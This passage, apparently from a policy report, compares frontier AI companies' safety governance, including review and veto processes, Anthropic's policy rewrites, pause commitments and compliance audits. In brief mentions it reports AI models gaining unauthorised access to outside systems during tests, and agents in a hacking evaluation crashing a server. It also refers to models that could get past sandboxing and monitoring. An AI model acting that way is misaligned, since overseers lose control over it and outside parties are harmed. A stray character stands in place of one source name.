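2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
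4. Internal overseers such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

The individual veto lets one worried executive stop a run that the others want, which is a real change from a system in which advisers recommend and leaders decide. But every listed reviewer works for OpenAI, and a veto is useless if nobody is willing to annoy their colleagues by using it. The dissent report may help, because it makes disagreement part of someone's job and gives an executive who wants to object a document to point to.

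In August, OpenAI said staff who received a top-priority alert were "expected to pause" the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under the September guidelines, the run now stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

卜 presents the guidelines as firm rules, but also reports that OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to change them. According to 卜, OpenAI is to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents once each investigation ends. Outsiders wouldn't learn from this whether anyone had used a veto, or what the dissent reports contained.

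OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing the model. Before and during internal deployment, it tests alignment and watches behaviour closely, and for external deployment it adds protection against misuse at scale. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research jobs have a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The review before internal deployment is probably the most valuable of these changes, because the 2025 framework requires little at that point unless a model has reached High in cybersecurity or Critical in any category.

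### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

OpenAI's documents mostly concern one model or one training run. Anthropic also makes an argument about the company as a whole in its Risk Reports, which its policy requires. Each report must estimate the remaining risk from each threat, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic can conclude that its models pose a significant risk and still go ahead, if it admits the risk and argues that the benefits are larger. OpenAI's standard doesn't formally weigh benefits against severe harm, although its leaders surely think about the benefits. Anthropic's approach is more candid about the trade-off, but it lets the company count the benefits of its own work, which it has an incentive to rate highly.

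Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* gives the main conclusion of the August 2026 report. Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, which it argued prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might otherwise require a pause. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its own work.

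Anthropic's conclusion depends on people following the safeguards, and there was already evidence that they sometimes don't. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests because someone had accidentally left them connected to the internet. Axios points out that the models didn't technically "escape" a sandbox. That makes them look better than OpenAI's models did, but the mistake is a problem for a safety argument that relies on staff setting up tests correctly.

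Anthropic's policy also gives it some room to depart from the practices it describes in a Risk Report. The company commits either to keep to those practices or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next report. Reports come out every three to six months, so the public might not learn that a condition had failed until long after Anthropic had relied on it.

Critics questioned whether either company could be trusted to judge its own work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and robustness of these efforts would depend on market pressures and on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally". He thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. His point about verification applies at least as much to Anthropic, because a company that decides not to pause relies on its internal evidence being correct.

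### The path of a decision

At OpenAI, staff send their reports to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its test results, its reasons for deploying and, for models above High, information on safeguards, though it may redact or summarise any of this. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so they may learn that leadership overruled the group even if the public doesn't.

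Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. They usually do this after making the decision, but the board and the trust must both approve the report if an argument about marginal, or added, risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead.

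An extra check is sensible here, because this is the argument a company is most likely to use when the absolute risk looks bad. However, the check applies only if someone decides that the argument played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so one of the two people whose decision would be checked also has a large say in whether the check applies. Anthropic publishes the report with its redactions marked. At least 200 employees see the full text, which makes it harder to hide something important behind a redaction.

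Google DeepMind's approval process is the hardest of the three to follow. Its current framework leaves approval of a safety case to the "appropriate governance function". *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes older wording that was a little more specific. When a model reached an alert threshold, bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve the response. All three councils are internal, and an outsider couldn't tell from that wording which would decide or whether one could overrule another.

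| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Experts who draft the Risk Report | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who else can block | Safety and Security Committee; for training runs, any senior reviewer under the September guidelines | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk is a major argument | No other body named |
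| What outsiders get | Test results, reasons and safeguards, possibly redacted | Risk Report with redactions marked | No promise to publish comparisons with rivals' models |

A board can normally overrule its managers regardless of the safety policy, so the "block" row shows only the special powers that these documents give.

### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI's committee gets its power to block from outside the company's own framework. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. According to Not For Private Gain, those that bear most directly on safety decisions are:

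- On safety and security matters, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, oversees safety practices across the business and can require changes, including a halt to a model's release.
- The business must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
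- Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, must have no seat on the board of the business.

The first of these goes further than anything in the Preparedness Framework. Directors who hold back a profitable model don't have to show that the delay was good for investors. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", and companies can describe a launch date as a commercial matter. The committee's exact contractual rights aren't public either.

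Another term requires the business to adopt the OpenAI Charter as the principles for pursuing its mission. This requirement is a better reason than anything in the Charter itself to think that the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it still applies, but Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the promise holds.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. He said that twice "we sort of formally requested a delay", that the committee's questions had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. It isn't publicly known which models were delayed, why, for how long, or whether this happened under the new terms. The lack of resistance might mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays caused them little trouble.

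The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because it didn't depend on anyone approving a release. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. The committee could step in only if it knew what was happening, and we don't know whether anyone told it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help them oversee the business.

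In September the OpenAI Foundation narrowed one gap by appointing Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the committee. He will observe meetings of the business's board without a vote, so his appointment appears to satisfy the requirement for a second separate director. He also gives the committee a member who can assess technical safety arguments without relying on their authors.

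The advisory group has no such outside backing. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI left the group's responsibility for judging safeguards out of its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to comply with California and EU rules. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and went beyond legal requirements. If both statements are true, OpenAI could bypass the advisory group without departing from the framework that California law makes it follow.

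### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

These bodies depend on staff who understand the risks. In August 2026, a dispute broke out over whether OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI shut the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

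An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. As of that update, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

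In both accounts, separate leaders handle separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether this still amounts to a team. It matters more whether anyone works on all the risks together. Constantin wrote that no single team now had a full view of the risks, and OpenAI effectively answered that Jain did. The division could cause trouble because the risks overlap. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to get past sandboxing and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. A biology specialist might therefore approve safeguards that a cybersecurity specialist would know the model could disable. OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear whether anyone below Jain is responsible for catching such a mistake.

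## When a company rewrites its promise

A company that can't keep a promise in its safety framework, or no longer wants to, can change the framework, and it will usually describe the new version as an improvement. Comparing the old and new texts, instead of relying on the announcement, helps readers judge whether it is.

It helps to start with the old version, because someone who reads only the new one won't notice a promise that has been deleted. A reader can list each trigger with the response the company owed, then look for the same pair in the new version. The promise is stronger if the trigger now comes earlier or the response demands more, and weaker if the trigger comes later or the response demands less. The company may also have moved the promise to another document, changed how binding it is, or dropped it. The next step is to find the model that came closest to the old trigger.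 A company that drops a threshold none of its models is near may only be tidying up, but if its newest model has almost reached the threshold, it owes a better explanation.

Companies sometimes publish their own comparisons of policy versions. Anthropic's policy page links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for version 3.0, which replaced nearly the whole policy.

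### Anthropic's change from version 2.2 to 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares its main duties with those in version 2.2, from May 2025.

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't meet a required standard: equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of comparable models until security is good enough | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Mostly gone |
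| Model helps people with basic training make weapons: ASL-3 protections | Keep ASL-3 protections or better for chemical and biological weapons | Kept, but gone for nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Model substantially helps state weapons programmes: ASL-4 protections, not yet defined | ASL-3-strength protections for more uses; advice to policymakers | Weaker; tougher security moved to the industry recommendations |
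| Model can do an entry-level researcher's job: ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment | A different threshold, for sabotage, with reporting as the response | Moved and weaker |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI progress: at least ASL-4 security | Security research, logging, alignment tests and outside review | Weaker on security, stronger on review |
| Cyberattacks: regular assessment, no threshold | Nothing | Moved to Anthropic's legal framework |
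| Tell the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 | Nothing | Gone |
| Rehearse a pause in training | Nothing | Gone |
| Inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release | Inform them promptly after approving a Risk Report; get their approval if added risk is a major argument | Weaker in general, stronger in one case |
| Publish summaries of test and safeguard reports | Publish an assessment of overall risk every three to six months | Stronger |

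The pause commitment drew most of the attention, and it was narrower than many people remember. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that meeting the security standard was enough to continue training, even if it couldn't meet the deployment standard. It could therefore have kept building larger versions of a model that was too dangerous to deploy, provided that the weights were protected from theft.

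Even so, the rewrite weakened Anthropic's promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would now pause even if it failed to meet the modest unilateral commitments it still makes. The lost rehearsals may matter too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), worries that without them Anthropic won't be ready to pause, or won't even consider it.

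Anthropic didn't lower any protection it already had in place. The losses are all in what it had promised to do about future models.

### How close a model had come

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully do an entry-level researcher's job. It added that confidently ruling out this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 then dropped this ability as a threshold.

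The timing looks bad because Anthropic had nearly reached the threshold it removed, but crossing it would not have forced a pause. Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it had activated in May 2025, and a written case on misalignment. On 10 February it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covers some of the same issues. The requirements would therefore have been fairly easy to meet.

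The threshold for dramatic acceleration was the demanding one, because it required security against state-backed thieves. According to thezvi, Anthropic anticipated in its first Roadmap that automated research could arrive as soon as early 2027, about a year after the rewrite. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* announcement, Anthropic openly explained that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. That is more honest than changing a policy in the week of a launch, but it also means that Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected keeping it to become a burden.

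### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which describe what it says would keep catastrophic risk reliably low. thezvi concludes that Anthropic's plan must be insufficient wherever it falls short of those recommendations. Anthropic would presumably agree, since it argues that no company can make the industry safe alone.

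The Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to replace the pressure that the pause commitment provided. Anthropic must publish it, possibly with redactions, and report whether it met the goals. It can change them, but says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. In the first Roadmap, for example, Anthropic aimed to publish proposals for policymakers by 1 July 2026 and to have world-class internal attack testing by 1 January 2027. Outsiders can check dated goals like these more easily than progress towards an ASL-4 standard that nobody had defined. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it met them, and it can keep training and releasing models if it misses one.

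Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every model it has released, along with internal models that pose significant extra risks, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such an internal model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that it qualifies. Williams and Freund consider this a meaningful step forward, because a model can be dangerous before release and no other frontier company was explaining its decisions in such a structured way.

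Anthropic may find that the risk from the whole industry is high and justify going ahead partly by the amount of risk it would add. If so, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with other companies', how much that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much from its public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. A highly capable model is roughly one that meets the threshold for automated research. The reviewers get a nearly complete copy of the report and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, but it doesn't have to wait for those comments before it acts.

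The new policy lets Anthropic release a model before publishing a Risk Report. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show before deployment that a model was far enough below the thresholds or that its safeguards met the required standard. thezvi considers this requirement the most important omission from the new policy. Even an honest report can't prevent a bad release if it is published two months later, though it would still inform the public.

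### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. It lists its commitments about competitors in an appendix:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
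- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

As thezvi points out, the appendix leaves out the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with worse safety measures. It would not oblige Anthropic to delay then. If five competitors were about to build highly capable models and four of them had excellent safeguards, the fifth's carelessness would be enough to release Anthropic from any obligation to delay.

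The older versions also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace it to 2023, when Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many people seem to have missed it.

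Before version 3.0, Anthropic needed grounds to think that a rival was dangerous before it could relax its safeguards. Now it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so that evidence will often be missing. Anthropic can then go ahead in cases where the old policy would have kept its safeguards in place.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

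| Version | Main changes | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clarifies what it means for AI progress to double in speed; states that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and gets regular briefings | Stronger |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
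| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction; sends complete reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Mixed |

Version 3.3 shows why it helps to check each half of a threshold separately. In version 3.0, from February, the threshold covered only weapons that threatened far more damage than COVID-19. In version 3.3, from May, Anthropic counts any weapon whose consequences would be at least comparable to COVID-19's. But the model must now be able to stand in for the scarce experts such a project needs, whereas before it only had to "significantly help". A model that could do half of an expert's work might have met the February threshold but would probably not meet the May one.

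In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that AI tools that only offset a slowdown in AI research don't count as dramatic acceleration. For example, if research would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools doubled it back to normal, that wouldn't qualify, because the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress. The reasoning is defensible, though AI tools could be doing much of the work before that test is met. A separate test, whether models could replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, might catch such a case.

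Anthropic updated its policy page again on 2 December 2026, so anyone relying on version 3.4 should first check there whether it is still in force.

### The arguments over the change

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might find it impossible to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that SL5, the top security level RAND defines, is "currently not possible".

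The last example doesn't show that the old policy's minimum security standard was out of reach. Anthropic cited a finding about RAND's SL5, but Williams and Freund equate the policy's ASL-4 standard with RAND's SL4, one level lower. Anthropic had said, however, that it might need more than ASL-4 for dramatic acceleration.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, also thought that the old policy created bad incentives. As Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. This is a serious argument, because a commitment to pause does little good if it biases the measurement that should trigger the pause. It also applies to every other company that tests its own models against a threshold that would be costly to cross. A company could respond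 by weakening the consequences of crossing the threshold, as Anthropic did, or by having someone else do the testing.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

The main objection is that people had relied on the promise. In the first of his two posts, thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accusing the critic of not reading the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to thezvi, Anthropic benefited from this impression, and breaking such promises makes it harder for people to trust the company and for laboratories and governments to coordinate.

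Not all of the critics think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said people who break promises should be held accountable. thezvi gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before having to act on it.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the update at first but became more positive as they studied it. They prefer an honest policy to a pause commitment that Anthropic would probably not have kept, and they value the Roadmap and Risk Reports. But they fear other companies will copy the weaker promises and not the new reporting. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, for example by requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

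### Whether a lone pause achieves anything

Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. The strength of this argument depends on the danger the pause is meant to prevent.

How much a delay protects the public from misuse depends largely on the company's lead over its rivals. Suppose Halden's new model would help criminals attack power grids, and Halden holds it back for six months. The delay protects the public for only one month if a rival releases an equivalent model by then, but for all six if every rival is at least nine months behind. In line with this, the duty to delay in Anthropic's appendix is strongest when the company is ahead.

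Accidents are different, because each company adds its own chance of causing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have an independent 2% chance per year of a catastrophic accident. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one company pauses and the other four continue, the chance falls by nearly a fifth, to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%.

Anthropic would reply that the remaining companies become more dangerous without a careful competitor. If their individual risk rose from 2% to 2.5%, the total would return to 9.6% (1 − 0.975⁴) and the pause would not have reduced it. So in this example, the careful company's presence has to reduce each rival's risk by at least a fifth to justify staying in the race. A smaller reduction would be enough if the company were safer than its rivals.

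Nobody knows whether Anthropic has that much influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which is some evidence that it does. But a company can do safety research on its existing models without building more capable ones, and building them may push rivals to hurry. Anthropic gives no estimate of these effects in its policy.

A pause might also persuade governments that the danger is real. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying deployment won't get the same reaction. But a company in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity" would have to stop without being able to prove the danger. The company might look alarmist, and its rivals would have little reason to follow.

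So the argument against a lone pause is plausible for some dangers and weak for others. It supports not pausing automatically more than it supports never pausing, and Anthropic doesn't claim that a company should never pause. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage, so a short pause by one company is at least possible.

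Even if this argument is right, people who relied on the promise can still object to how Anthropic made it. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that reckless competitors might make restraint pointless, since the first version of its policy included an exception for that case. It could have put the exception next to the promise and corrected employees who made the promise sound firmer than it was. Someone can reasonably agree with the new policy and still trust Anthropic's next long-term promise less.

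### OpenAI's changes in April 2025

OpenAI had added a competitor clause of its own ten months earlier, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
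4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders will know if OpenAI claims the exception. The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because it concerns only added risk. The fourth limits how far OpenAI can reduce its safeguards, but that limit depends on the most careless developer. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly reduce its own and still be more protective.

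OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in version 2. Under the first version, from December 2023, it could not release a model that still rated High for persuasion once safeguards were in place. Its o1 model had rated Medium, one level below. OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025. The next day it released o3, a more capable model, which it had assessed only in the three remaining categories. There is no sign that o3 would have rated High for persuasion, but the public had no rating to check.

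### Whether four companies weakened their pause commitments

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the panel calling this "moving the goalposts". Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns, so the finding is worth checking against the companies' own texts.

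The finding is plainly right about Anthropic. It is also fair to say that OpenAI weakened its promise, though not that it eliminated it. In 2023, OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if the risk was still Critical after safeguards. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework still requires a halt, but the halt can end once OpenAI has specified the safeguards needed.

Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests. It could choose the other protocols, so this was never a firm promise to stop. Version 3.1 only implies a halt, so the commitment became weaker.

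The finding about Meta is harder to confirm. METR still counted a halting condition in the company's framework in December 2025, so if Meta weakened that promise, it probably did so in the seven months before the reviewers reported.

### Promises that depend on other companies

Companies that won't stop alone could make conditional commitments, in which each says what it will do if the others do the same. Halden might promise not to train a more capable model until outside testers have approved its safeguards, as long as its four closest competitors make and keep the same promise. That removes much of the competitive disadvantage, but Halden needs some way to see what the others are doing. Otherwise each company can suspect the rest of cheating and use that as an excuse to break its own promise.

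*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* describes a proposal that OpenAI made on 30 November 2026, in a post by Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and raise those limits as confidence in safety grows. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model.

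OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10. The measure takes little compute and is hard to dispute, but companies would have to use the same text, divide it into words the same way, and keep it out of training. Perplexity could also miss progress, because training a model to work through long tasks can make it far more capable without making it better at predicting text.

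OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or what a developer must show to pass the monitoring check. It would also help to know who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause. The proposal doesn't bind anyone, including OpenAI, until developers settle these questions.

Even a complete agreement might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between competitors to hold back better products could easily look like one. A good motive may not make it legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Courts are usually more tolerant of technical safety standards, especially if the process for setting them is open and doesn't shut out competitors. A shared test of whether people can monitor a model would therefore be easier to defend than a shared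 limit on capability, and OpenAI's proposal has elements of both.

The law also reflects a worry that large companies could use safety rules to protect their position. Mistral, a French developer that publishes its models' weights, told Axios in July that it saw a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

A government could largely remove the legal problem by setting the limits itself, because companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Anthropic's appendix probably reduces the problem too, because Anthropic decides alone how to respond to what it sees its competitors doing. But without shared tests or outside inspectors, it may never have enough evidence about them to be obliged to delay.

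## Comparing conduct with the text

A company may break a promise without changing its wording. An outsider can check for this by building a compliance record, a short file that lists one duty next to what the company did about it.

The record starts with the version of the policy in force on the day of the conduct, which is easy to get wrong. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and defended this by saying that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. A complaint would have to rest on an older promise, because the promise to publish test results for "major deployments" comes from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April. Anthropic makes this step easier by listing the date each version of its policy took effect. A model it released on 23 February 2026 would fall under version 2.2, and one released a day later under version 3.0.

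A reviewer records the duty word for word, then adds public evidence with dates and saved copies, since companies edit their web pages. The reviewer then gives the company a chance to reply and records its answer or its refusal to give one. An answer may supply a missing fact, or it may change when someone asks a second time.

The last entry grades the promise. The grade is "kept" or "broken" if public evidence settles the matter. It is "disputed" if the company and its critics disagree about what the words required or what happened, and both have some support. If the evidence that would settle it isn't public, the grade is "impossible to tell".

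That last grade is different from a breach, though people often confuse the two. Suppose the invented company Halden starts selling its power-grid model and publishes nothing about the four weeks of test attacks it promised to run. It may have run them and kept the results private, so there is no public evidence either way. But if Halden had promised to *publish* the results by 1 March and they weren't on its website on 2 March, it would have broken that promise.

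### The White House commitments of 2023

The most thorough compliance record so far covers the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration negotiated in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed that July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments without agreeing what would count as keeping them. Wang, Huang and colleagues therefore wrote their own rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. For the security of model weights, they looked for secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

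A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Disagreement on nearly a quarter of the pairs is high for yes-or-no scoring, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to the vague wording of the commitments.

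OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The mean score was 53.3% and the median 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
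|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Fourteen companies got full marks, some because they make no such content |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium; only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with government |
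| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | No more than six companies scored anything |

The top score is high partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them still averaged 83.9%, the best result for any commitment. Weight security is the weakest commitment on either of its two figures. They differ because Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another, which raises the average from 17% to 23%.

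The study's main limitation is that it scores public disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything. For the other seven, a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and most of those zeros would be "impossible to tell" in a compliance record. This matters most for weight security, since publishing details of how a company guards its weights could help thieves. The need for secrecy can't justify every zero, though, because at least one company gave public evidence on each of the three security indicators. It is an even weaker excuse for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because people need to know about a reward for it to encourage them to report.

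The method can also give a company too much credit. The researchers ignored journalism and leaks, so Fortune's reporting on the superalignment computing pledge could not count against OpenAI. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. A company may also report what its models can do because that helps to sell them, so a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything.

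The study may have marked some companies down for models their promises didn't cover. It scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments next to the actions it has taken on each. The page is Anthropic's own account, but it gives outside critics specific claims to check.

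### The Seoul deadline

According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies at the May 2024 summit agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. They also agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and explain how they would stay below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

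Outsiders can judge whether companies met this duty without access to internal information, because it was a duty to publish. The table covers the sixteen original signatories and the four that joined later. It draws partly on copies of METR's index from March and December 2025, both of which list the same six companies as having no framework.

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
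| Draft by the deadline, fuller version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published by March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower or different | IBM, Samsung |
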